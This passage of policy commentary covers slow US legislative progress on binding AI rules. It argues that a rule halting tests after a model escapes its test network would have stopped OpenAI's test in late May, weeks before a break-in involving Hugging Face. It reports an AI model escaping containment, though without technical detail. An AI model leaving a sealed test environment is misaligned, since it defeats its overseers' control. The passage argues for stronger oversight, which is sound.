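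Progress on binding rules has been much slower. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. More than four months after the disclosure, Congress has not passed a law that would let the government halt a dangerous model. That may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House might respond coolly, according to Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

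A sceptic can argue that the break-in did little damage and deserved a limited response. That is a good reason not to expect a halt after one such incident, but a trigger could have required a much smaller step. If a rule had required any test to stop after a model escaped the test network, until an outsider had checked the repairs, OpenAI would have had to stop its test in late May, weeks before the break-in. That rule is easy to write with hindsight, but nobody needed to predict an attack on Hugging Face to see that a model should not leave a sealed test.
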